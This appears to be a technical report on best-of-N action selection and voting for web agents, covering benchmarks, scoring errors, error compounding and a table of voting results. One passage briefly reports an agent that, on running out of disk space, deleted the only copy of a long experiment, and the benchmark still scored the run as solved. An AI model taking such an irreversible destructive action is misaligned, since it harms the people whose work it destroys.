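# Best-of-N action selection and task decomposition for web agents

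## What does a web agent do at each step, and where can extra computation go?

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser to carry out a task stated in ordinary language, such as cancelling an order or finding a flight. The model produces only text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns the current page into a prompt, converts the model's reply into a click or a keystroke, and records what has happened so far. A step is one round of observing the page and executing one action, and a trajectory is the full sequence of pages and actions in one attempt.

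Web agents often fail on tasks they have solved before, because the model samples its output at random and small errors compound over a long trajectory. Developers can train a better model, or they can keep the same model and use more computation while it runs, which is called test-time scaling. This report covers two forms of test-time scaling. Best-of-N action selection samples several possible actions at each step and executes only one of them, and task decomposition splits a task into subtasks.

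### One task, step by step

In one task, a web agent must use the administration panel of an online shop to name the three best-selling products of January 2023. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution. The agent has to open the Reports menu, choose Bestsellers, set the period to "Month", enter the first and last day of January, run the report and check that three rows appear.

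At each step the scaffold sends the model the task, the actions taken so far and the current page. The model writes some reasoning and then one structured action, for example `do(action="Click", element="549")`, where the number identifies an element of the page. The scaffold executes the click, the browser shows the resulting page, and the cycle repeats until the model issues an action that stops the run with an answer or the run hits a step limit, which Gan and colleagues set at 15 or 25. The agent failed a related task, a sales report for February, because it entered the right dates but stopped without running the report.

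Ning, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of WebAgents*, write the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = f_\Theta(T, s_t, \{a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\}), \qquad s_{t+1} = S(a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the user's instruction, $s_t$ the page at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $f_\Theta$ the model with trained parameters $\Theta$, and $S$ the website. Test-time scaling leaves $\Theta$ fixed and changes how the scaffold gets $a_t$ from the model, how many times it runs the loop, or what it substitutes for $T$.

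*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) can show the model a page as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a condensed version of the HTML that lists each relevant element with its role and text. In the two text formats, every element has a number, so an "Add to Cart" button might appear as element 1582 and the matching action would be `click [1582]`. These numbers make it easier to count votes for an action, because two clicks on the same numbered element are plainly the same action, while two clicks given as screen coordinates may differ by a few pixels and still hit the same button.

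A web agent chooses from a small set of actions. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, allow eight: click, type, hover, scroll, choose from a dropdown, search, go back, and exit with a final message. Their scaffold rejects a reply that contains more than one action or refers to an element that isn't on the page, and lets the model retry up to five times. The prompt keeps all earlier reasoning and actions but only the latest page in full. When Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold that keeps every page, in *cotomi Act*, the input grew to about 57,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by step 20. This growth is one reason to give parts of a long task to separate sessions.

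### Where extra computation can go

A developer with computation to spare can put it in five places.

- More reasoning per action. The model can write a longer analysis before it commits itself, or the scaffold can add calls around the action. Gan and colleagues added two after every action, one to compare the result with the intention and one to update a written memory. With them a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, passed 31 of 165 tasks, up from 23.
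- More candidate actions per step. The scaffold asks the model N times what to do on the same page and executes one of the proposals. The rejected candidates never touch the website.
- More whole attempts. The agent runs the task several times from the start, and something or someone picks one result. This is easy in a sandbox that resets and awkward in a real shop, where the first attempt may already have sent the order.
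- More steps. A higher limit gives the agent room to recover from a mistake, and also room to go in circles. Of 102 failed runs that Gan and colleagues examined under the 25-step limit, 32 failed mainly because the agent kept scrolling up and down without learning anything new.
- More sub-agents. Separate model sessions, each with its own context, handle separate subtasks, one after another or in parallel.

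The rest of this report focuses on candidate actions and sub-agents. It treats longer reasoning, repeated attempts and higher step limits as alternative uses of the same computation budget.

### Two meanings of "best-of-N"

In its common sense, best-of-N means choosing by score: the model produces N outputs, a second model or a program rates each one, and the highest-rated output wins. Oyamada and colleagues use the same phrase for a vote. Their scaffold samples N candidate actions, usually five or fewer, and executes the one that most of the samples propose. If $n_t(a)$ is the number of the N candidates at step $t$ that amount to action $a$, and $q(s_t, a)$ is the score that a rater gives to $a$ on the page $s_t$, the two rules are

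$$a_t = \arg\max_a \frac{n_t(a)}{N} \quad \text{(vote)}, \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a q(s_t, a) \quad \text{(score)}$$

Suppose the agent has filled in the dates for the bestseller report and the scaffold samples five candidates for the next action. Three click the button that runs the report, one retypes a date, and one ends the run with a guess. A majority vote would select the click. A scorer could pick any of the three actions. Unlike a vote, it can therefore select a correct action that only a minority of samples proposed, but it can also reject a correct action that the majority proposed. This report uses "best-of-N" for both selection rules.

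Counting votes is harder when actions contain free text. One sample may exit with "N/A" and another with "Not found", and a naive count treats these as different actions. Lee and colleagues use an extra model call to merge such duplicates before counting.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few test sets. One of them, WebArena, has 812 tasks written from 241 templates. They run on self-hosted sites that imitate real ones: a shop, the shop's administration panel, a forum, a GitLab server for software projects, a map and Wikipedia. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) lists a limit of 30 steps per task. For tasks that call for an answer, the scorer checks for an exact match, for required phrases, or for equivalence as judged by a language model. For the rest, a program inspects the website afterwards, for example to check whether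 a new post is in the right forum and contains the requested words. A few tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to say so.

Zhou and colleagues also asked five computer science students to try one task from each of 170 templates. The students succeeded on 78.24% of the tasks, taking 110 seconds on average. Oyamada and colleagues test their own agent on this subset, which they count as 179 tasks. The students' success rate is a modest standard, since half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or task incomplete.

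WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, small enough to run repeatedly. Lee and colleagues' agent needed about 8 to 12 steps per task, and programs check the results. The same study also uses GoBrowse, a set of 341 shorter tasks that take 4 to 6 steps, with a model judging the results. The agent already solves more than 80% of the GoBrowse tasks without extra sampling, so there is little room for improvement.

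Online-Mind2Web tests agents on the live web. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) assembled 300 tasks on 136 public websites and sorted them by the number of steps a person needs. Of these, 83 take at most five steps, 143 take six to ten, and 74 take eleven or more. Lee and colleagues' agent averaged 17.4 steps. Because live sites change, runs can't be graded against stored answers. Instead, a model lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the run succeeded.

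Multimodal-Mind2Web contains recordings of over 2,000 tasks, with saved pages and screenshots. The agent predicts the next action at each step of a human demonstration. Because the pages are static, the agent cannot explore, and a sensible alternative route counts as a mistake.

Where there is little evidence from web agents, results from phone and desktop agents help. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in phone apps, and OSWorld has 369 tasks on a desktop computer, with episodes of roughly 30 actions. In both benchmarks, scripts written for each task inspect the device's final state.

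### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes in one attempt each, often averaged over several rounds. Two further measures describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the runs are independent and there are $M$ tasks, the expected values are

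$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k$$

An agent that solves every task half of the time and one that always solves the same half of the tasks both have a success rate of 50%. Over four runs, the first has a pass@4 (the chance that at least one run succeeds) of 94% and a pass^4 (the chance that all four succeed) of 6%, while the second scores 50% on both. Someone who hands over a routine job every morning cares about pass^k. Pass@k is the highest success rate that choosing among k attempts could achieve, and reaching it requires a way to recognise a successful run.

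### How far to trust a score

All of these measures depend on a scorer that can tell success from failure, and scorers make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) audited 150 public trajectories that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The audit found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task itself was broken, such as an OSWorld question about the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery data. The error rate varied with the type of checker, from 5 of 23 verdicts on WebArena to none of 24 on WorkArena, a business software benchmark whose checkers read database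 records directly. These subsamples are small, and the reviewers did not always agree. The audit also left out runs marked as successes, so it did not measure how often checkers pass failed runs.

Gan and colleagues reviewed the failed runs of GPT-5.5 on all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks under four conditions. In each condition, they found 9 to 14 successes that had been marked as failures, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. These were 8% to 11% of the marked failures, close to the 10.7% of rejected successes in the audit by Dong and colleagues.

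The undercount varies between agents, so it can change their ranking. Xue and colleagues tabulate results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web trajectories with human labels. On its WebArena tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3% according to the human labels, but the official rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, reversing their order. The human labels are imperfect too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 high-quality runs labelled as successes in that collection and rejected eight.

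Model judges pass some failed runs and fail some successful ones. The best general-purpose version of Xue and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge of the same design matched human labels on 129 of 150 runs, passing 7 failures and failing 14 successes. Agreement is lower on phones and desktops. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single-pass model judge matched the official checkers on 78% of AndroidWorld runs and 73% of OSWorld runs. Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *VeriCUA*'s more thorough verifier contradicted the benchmark's label on 81 of 814 recorded runs, and a second model, which saw neither verdict, disagreed with the benchmark on 51 of those 81.

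Scoring also differs between papers that use the same benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a WebArena set-up in which five GPT-4.1 judges can vote on the final output, and Oyamada and colleagues had three people recheck every automatic verdict. Scores from these two papers are not directly comparable with scores from the unmodified checker.

Let $s$ be an agent's true success rate, $m$ the share of successes that the scorer misses and $f$ the share of failures that it passes. The measured rate is $(1-m)s + f(1-s)$. If $m$ and $f$ are the same for two agents, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by $1-m-f$. Gan and colleagues' scorer missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes that reviewers confirmed, so with no false passes a real gain of four points would show up as three or slightly more. That error is tolerable, but comparisons become less reliable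 when a method changes $m$ itself, for example by changing how the agent words its final answer. In the 15-step runs, agents with and without written hints tied at 49 tasks each, but after human review the agents with hints led by 61 to 58. Without hints, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps seemed to reduce the number of successful tasks from 49 to 43, but after review the drop was only from 58 to 57.

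Scores also vary by chance. At a success rate near 40%, the standard error of a single score is about 3.8 points on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite and 1.7 points on all 812 WebArena tasks. Comparing two methods task by task removes some of the noise, but often not enough. In Gan and colleagues' 25-step runs, the agent solved 20 tasks with hints that it had failed without them, and failed 14 that it had solved without them. The net gain was 3.6 points, and a paired test gave p = 0.39. A lead of two or three points on WebArena-Lite from one run per task could therefore be due to chance. Averaging over repeated runs makes such a lead more credible. Lee and colleagues average three runs on WebArena-Lite but were limited to one on Online-Mind2Web.

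## Why might more samples make a long task more reliable, and when do they fail to?

The simplest model of a long task assumes that every step must be right. If a web agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes a task of $T$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^T$$

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step completes a 15-step task only 46% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the task length $H_s$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

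$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The success rate drops to one half after about 14 steps if the step accuracy $p$ is 95%, after 69 steps if it is 99%, and after 693 steps if it is 99.9%. Small gains in step accuracy therefore make much longer tasks possible, which is the argument for spending extra computation on single steps. The formula is a useful starting point, but it assumes that $p$ is constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake, and neither is true on the web.

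### Votes and perfect selectors

Suppose each page offers two possible actions, one right and one wrong, and the scaffold draws an odd number $N$ of independent samples. The majority is right with probability

$$P_{\text{vote}} = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

Coverage, the probability that at least one of the samples is right, is the counterpart of pass@k for a single step:

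$$P_{\text{cov}} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Like pass@k, it is a ceiling. Only a perfect selector, one that recognises the right action whenever a sample contains it, would reach it.

With $p$ at 95% and five samples, the vote is wrong only if three or more samples are wrong, which happens 0.12% of the time. Over 15 steps, the success rate rises from 46% to about 98%. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, the length at which half of all tasks fail rises from 14 steps to about 600.

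But some steps in real tasks are harder than others. Lee and colleagues describe many routine steps, such as filling in a form, on which nearly all candidates agree, and a smaller number of turning points on which they differ widely. Suppose instead that the model is right 99% of the time on 13 steps and 40% of the time on the other two. The table compares this agent with two agents whose steps are all equally hard.

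| Step accuracy | One sample | Vote of five | Perfect selector over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps at 95% | 46% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 15 steps at 91.1% | 25% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 13 steps at 99%, 2 at 40% | 14% | 10% | 85% |

The agents in the last two rows have the same average step accuracy, but voting makes one very reliable and the other worse. The one that gets worse is more likely to choose the wrong action on each hard step, and a vote of five lowers its chance of choosing correctly there from 40% to 32%. Voting makes the model's most likely action even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. Gan and colleagues' agent, which entered the correct dates for a sales report and then stopped without running it, may have been at such a step. If the model usually stops at that point, most of the five samples will propose stopping.

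But on each hard step, the right action is among the five samples 92% of the time, so a perfect selector would complete 85% of the tasks. A better selection rule could therefore raise the completion rate from 10% to up to 85% with the same model and number of samples.

### Where the idea came from

Voting over sampled outputs began with questions that have one short answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method requires that answers come from a fixed set, so that votes can be counted, and that wrong chains of reasoning reach the same answer less often than right ones.

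In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open coding model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. In programming, automatic tests can pick out the working fix, so higher coverage leads to better performance. Web agents seldom have such a test for a single click.

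The same year, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, showed that more votes can lower accuracy. They ran GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy often rose with the number of votes and then fell. Their explanation is a mixture of easy questions, on which the model favours the right answer, and hard ones, on which it favours a wrong answer. With two possible answers, a share $\alpha$ of easy questions, and accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on easy and hard questions, the number of votes at the peak is about

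$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

If 70% of the questions are easy, with $p_1$ at 85%, and the rest are hard, with $p_2$ at 40%, accuracy rises from 71.5% with one sample to a peak of 77.8% with seven, then falls towards 70% as the number of votes grows. The early votes mostly fix slips on easy questions. Once few slips remain, further votes mainly make errors on hard questions more likely.

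### What an unlimited number of votes would choose

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) studies what happens to voting as the number of samples grows without bound. The vote shares approach the model's answer probabilities, so the vote always returns the model's most probable answer. The result is then certain to be right if that answer is correct, but taking more samples won't help if it is wrong.

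To win a vote between two options, the right answer needs a probability above one half, but with more options it only has to be the most common. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states that, in the limit of many samples, a vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most probable one, while coverage grows as long as that answer has any probability. Komiyama and colleagues drew 85 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for each of the 30 problems in AIME2025, a mathematics competition. On one problem, 20% of the answers were right, and the right answer won the vote because the wrong answers were scattered. On another, 16.5% were right, and the vote failed because a single wrong answer was more common.

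Unlimited sampling is impossible, so Komiyama and colleagues give a rule for stopping early. It works as follows.

1. Draw one more answer from the model and update the count for each distinct answer.
2. Estimate the probability $P$ that the leading answer really is the model's most probable one. The rule describes the unknown answer probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to one. Its parameters are the counts so far, plus a small weight for answers that have not appeared yet. A program draws 1,000 sets of shares from this distribution and counts how often the leader has the largest share.
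3. Convert $P$ into a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour the leader. If $s$ distinct answers have appeared, this is approximately $s\,P/(1-P)$.
4. Stop if the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of samples reaches a fixed maximum, and return the most common answer. Otherwise go back to the beginning.

The experiments used a weight of 0.3 for unseen answers and a maximum of 100 samples, and the program added one to each count to stop sooner. With these settings, two matching answers give a Bayes factor of about 37, so sampling stops there if the threshold is 30. A two-to-one split gives only about 4, so sampling continues. The number of samples grows roughly with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples.

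On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the stopping rule matched the accuracy of ten fixed samples with an average of three, and the accuracy of 100 with an average of about ten. It saved a smaller share of tokens, because it stops soonest on easy problems, which need short answers anyway. The rule measures confidence that an answer is the one the model gives most often, not that it is correct. On one AIME2025 problem, none of GPT-OSS-20B's 85 answers was correct, and the vote returned the wrong answer 147.

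Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on AIME2024, AIME2025, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. They also used olympiad problems and a task of finding errors in Japanese clinical texts. Each question has one correct answer, and none of the tasks involves an agent. For GPT-OSS-20B, going from one sample to the limit of infinitely many samples raised accuracy from 74.4% to 90.0% on AIME2025, but only from 64.2% to 72.2% on GPQA-Diamond.

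In a comparison of selection rules over five samples, the gap between voting and coverage varied widely by benchmark. On MATH500, random choice scored 93.9%, the vote 95.3% and a perfect selector 95.6%, so voting captured most of the possible gain. On GPQA-Diamond, the same three scores were 67.7%, 70.1% and 86.0%. The other selectors tested there, including models trained to rate answers and GPT-OSS-20B judging its own answers, scored between 67.7% and 70.2%, so none closed much of the 16-point gap between voting and a perfect selector. Part of that gap is luck, since five random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time. A lucky correct click on a web page works as well as a reasoned one, but a selector still has to recognise it.

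The same framework covers votes among several models. For each sample, the scaffold picks model $i$ with probability $w_i$, and in the limit the winner is the answer with the highest weighted average probability:

$$a = \arg\max_j \sum_i w_i\, p_{ij}$$

With a single sample, it is best to put all the weight on the strongest model. With many samples, adding a weaker model can help because it may correct the combined answer on questions where the strong model gives a wrong answer only slightly more often than the right one. Each question is answered correctly when the weights fall within a certain region, and Komiyama and colleagues use an integer programming solver to find weights that fall within as many of these regions as possible.

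With unlimited samples, GPT-OSS-20B solves 27 of the 30 AIME2025 problems and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning solves 25. A 70:30 mixture of the two solves 28, because Phi-4-reasoning favours the right answer on a problem that the stronger model gets wrong. One extra problem is weak evidence, and the gain depends on knowing the right weights. When Komiyama and colleagues fitted weights on AIME2024 and applied them to AIME2025, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 three-model combinations and did worse in the other 59.

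### Samples that share a mistake

Samples drawn from one model for the same page do not influence each other, but they share a prompt and a set of preferences, so they tend to be wrong on the same pages. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives a standard correction. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples, $N$ samples are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

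independent ones. In the earlier example with 13 easy steps and two hard ones, the correlation across steps is about 0.5, because a wrong sample is a strong sign that the step is one of the hard ones. Five samples are then worth 1.7, and no number of samples is worth more than about two. Even this understates the problem: $N_{\text{eff}}$ never falls below one, whereas a vote on a hard step does worse than a single sample.

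One remedy is to give each sample a different prompt. Nitarach tried this on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems with eight samples each. With identical prompts, voting solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures of prompts solved 40, 40 and 38, so they made no detectable difference. With 20 samples, the same model produced at least one correct answer on about 45.5 problems. A better selector could therefore solve more problems than voting does, though some of the gap comes from the larger number of samples.

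Reasoning before answering may make shared mistakes more common. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the same models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This did limited damage overall because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the spread of answers could decide the result. Web agents usually write out their reasoning before each action, so agreement among their candidates could be weaker evidence of a correct action than it appears.

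It is also hard to tell from a few samples which questions are safe to vote on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that, for small models on hard science questions, voting over 64 samples is often less accurate than taking a single sample. Checking two warning signs that take little compute, the level of agreement and the entropy of the model's word choices, could not prevent this.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed the same multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, partly because the models shared errors and partly because an equal vote counts weak models' answers as much as strong ones'. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the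 questions, but 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Failures on the web also follow patterns. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of a small agent on Online-Mind2Web. In 29 the agent clicked the same spot at least four times although the page did not change, in 22 it kept going back, and in 20 it ended with a string of scrolls. Agents built on stronger models also repeat actions. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), loops of repeated actions made up 72% of failures for a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent that worked only from the visual interface, and 63% for a similar Claude Opus 4.7 agent. Agents that read the page as text more often stopped before the task was done.

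Loops are indirect evidence, since they show repetition over time, not agreement among samples drawn for one page. But an agent that repeats a useless click likely assigns it a high probability, and in that case most of five fresh samples would be the same click.

### Mistakes that the agent can undo

A web agent can recover from many mistakes, for example by closing a menu it opened in error, but the formula $p^T$ treats every mistake as fatal. When Gan and colleagues reviewed failed runs, they looked for the first action, omission or belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing within the remaining steps, and did not count harmless exploration as an error.

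Most estimates of how often agents recover from mistakes come from non-web tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of coding, terminal and science agents, and found that agents went on to solve the task after a first mistake in 30.5% of runs. It did not count harmless detours as mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps in tool-use tasks, as judged by a stronger model.

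If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes without penalty, its effective step accuracy rises from $p$ to $p + (1-p)r$. With $p$ at 95% and $r$ at 30%, the success rate over 15 steps is 59% instead of 46%, so voting can add less.

When a wrong action is harmless, voting can slow the agent down. Suppose a page does not react to a wrong click, and the model picks the right button 40% of the time and the same wrong button otherwise. An agent that takes one sample per step needs 2.5 tries on average to click the right button. With a vote of five it needs about 3.2, and with a large number of votes it almost never succeeds. Voting removes most of the random variation between steps that helps an agent out of a loop.

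Other actions can't be undone. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. On the web, sending an order or a message is similarly final. Selecting the right action matters much more at these steps than for an ordinary click, because the agent can't try again.

### Several right actions on one page

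A web page often allows several good actions, unlike a maths problem with one correct answer. An agent looking for a product can type its name into the search box or open the right category. Suppose the model searches 30% of the time, opens the category 30% of the time, and clicks on an irrelevant advertisement 40% of the time. A single sample is right 60% of the time, but a vote over many samples picks the advertisement almost every time because the two good actions split the vote.

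Lee and colleagues merge equivalent candidates before counting votes, but this prevents a split vote only when the candidates are the same action in different words. Searching and opening a category are different actions that serve the same purpose, so they can still split the vote. A selector that scores each action separately avoids this because it can give both a high score.

Komiyama and colleagues' stopping rule would also waste samples here. If two good actions are equally likely, the gap between them is zero, so the rule tends to keep sampling up to its maximum, even though either action would work.

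### Choices that change later steps

Each action changes the page and adds to the history that the model reads at the next step. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Some of this correlation arises because difficult tasks produce more errors throughout, but one mistake can also lead to others. In a desktop software example from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), an agent made an error, then searched for an installation option in the wrong dropdown and eventually abandoned its original plan.

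Sinha and colleagues tested the effect directly. They gave models a dictionary pairing words with numbers, asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn, and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were affected too, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not. The researchers also read labelled failures on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and judged that about a third looked similar, with agents repeating or building on their own earlier mistakes.

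Because of this dependence, the estimate $p^T$ changes with how $p$ is measured. The probability that all steps are right is exactly the product of the probabilities that each step is right given that all earlier ones were. Average accuracy over all recorded steps is lower than these conditional probabilities because it includes steps that agents took after going astray. If an agent is right on 90% of all steps but on 96% of those that follow a clean history, $p^T$ over 15 steps is 21% using the first figure and 54% using the second. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, accordingly treats independent compounding as a baseline rather than an established law, and reports that runs either go well or derail badly.

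If early mistakes cause later ones, preventing them is worth more than the formula suggests. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the original error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, some of which included a web-browsing agent. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch such errors in time.

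In their running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues sampled answers from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at every turn and took a vote, with enough samples to use as many tokens as written reasoning would. Voting improved accuracy only marginally, leaving it far below what the same model achieved by reasoning before each answer.

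## Does a majority vote over candidate actions raise task success?

Voting on browser actions has produced mixed results. In the main controlled study, Lee and colleagues at Berkeley found that it raised the success rate by about four percentage points on WebArena-Lite and one point on GoBrowse, but lowered it by more than seven points on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web. These results depend partly on how the scaffold matches equivalent proposals before counting votes.

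### Counting votes on actions

At each step, the scaffold does five things.

1. It sends the same prompt to the model N times and receives N replies, each with some reasoning and one action.
2. It parses each reply into a structured action, such as "click element 549" or "type 'mouse' into element 12".
3. It merges equivalent actions into groups.
4. It divides the size of each group by N to get the vote shares.
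5. It executes one action from the largest group and discards the rest.

The vote counts only the action in each reply, so two replies with different reasoning but the same button click are two votes for that click. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) does the same for software agents. It draws 16 samples per step and compares only the part of each reply that contains the action.

A majority vote picks the action with the most votes, even if that is less than half, so it matters whether the scaffold merges equivalent actions. Suppose an agent is looking for a wireless mouse in an online shop. Of five candidate actions, three search for "wireless mouse", "Wireless Mouse" and "mouse wireless", and two click on the Electronics category. If the scaffold compares the exact text, the click wins with two votes, because each search gets only one. If it merges the searches, they win by three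 votes to two.

### Merging typed text and final answers

Clicks on numbered elements are easy to merge, but free text is harder. Lee and colleagues use an extra language-model call, the "semantic deduplicator", to merge actions that type, search or end the run with a message. The scaffold first checks that the actions have the same type and target element. The model then groups texts with the same intent and picks a representative of each group. It may ignore minor paraphrases and differences in capitalisation, spacing and punctuation, but must not merge "apple store" with "apple id login". If the match is uncertain, it keeps the texts apart.

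If the model fails to merge two versions of the same search, they split the vote, which can change the outcome. If it merges texts that a website treats differently, such as two date formats when a form accepts only one, the winning group may contain both a working action and a broken one. The scaffold then executes whichever action the model chose to represent the group, so this mistake can change the outcome too. Telling the model to keep doubtful cases separate reduces wrong merges but makes missed merges more common.

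The final answers "N/A" and "Not found" mean the same thing to a person, so it makes sense to count their votes together. But some WebArena tasks require an exact match, so the wording chosen to represent the merged answers could decide whether the scorer accepts the answer. Merging could therefore change the measured success rate even when it does not change what the agent does on the website.

Some scaffolds have a model count the votes. For votes over the final answers of complete attempts, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gives a model a prompt to group equivalent answers, count each group and return the answer from the largest. If groups tie, the model returns the answer that came first. This takes a single call, but the model can miscount as well as misjudge which answers match.

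### Merging clicks that land close together

Clicks given as screen coordinates need merging too. One solution is to divide the screen into a grid and merge clicks in the same cell, but this can separate clicks that are close together. For example, if a screen 1,280 pixels wide is divided into 100 columns, one cell border falls at 128 pixels, so clicks at 127 and 129 pixels count as different actions even though they are almost certainly meant for the same button.

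Region voting avoids such borders. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, draw a square with sides of 50 pixels around each sampled click. If $R_k$ is the square around click $k$, every pixel $(x,y)$ receives as many votes as there are squares that cover it:

$$v(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[(x,y)\in R_k\right]$$

The program selects the area of the screen with the highest count, or the largest such area if several separate ones tie. Some models output a box around the target instead of a point, and these boxes replace the squares. Squares that are too small may not overlap even when the clicks are on the same large button, while squares that are too large can combine votes for neighbouring buttons.

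Du and colleagues tested how often a model finds the right element when an instruction describes it, which is only one part of a web agent's job. They compared 64 samples at temperature 0.5 with the greedy answer on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of phone, desktop and web screens. Accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points for three models that output boxes, and by zero to one percentage point for four that output points. On a harder set of professional software screens, one of those four lost 0.8 percentage points. Most screen agents output points, so their gain is likely to be the smaller one. The method also requires the model to roughly recognise the target, because it can correct clicks that scatter around the right button but can't help if most of them land elsewhere.

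A web agent also types, scrolls and stops, so region voting needs a way to compare clicks with other actions. In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the group of clicks as many votes as the pixel with the most votes, and merge other actions only if they match exactly. If the clicks win, the agent executes the candidate click nearest the centre of the winning region. Ties go to the group that contains the greedy action.

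### The Berkeley study

Lee and colleagues ran the same agent with 1, 5, 10 and 20 candidate actions per step. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a ReAct prompt, under which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent received each page as simplified HTML. Results for WebArena-Lite and GoBrowse are averages over three runs, and those for Online-Mind2Web are from one run. Token counts are per task and include input and output across all model calls.

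| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens | GoBrowse | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 | 86.9% | 47,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 | 87.8% | 249,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million | 88.0% | 481,000 |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million | 87.8% | 995,000 |

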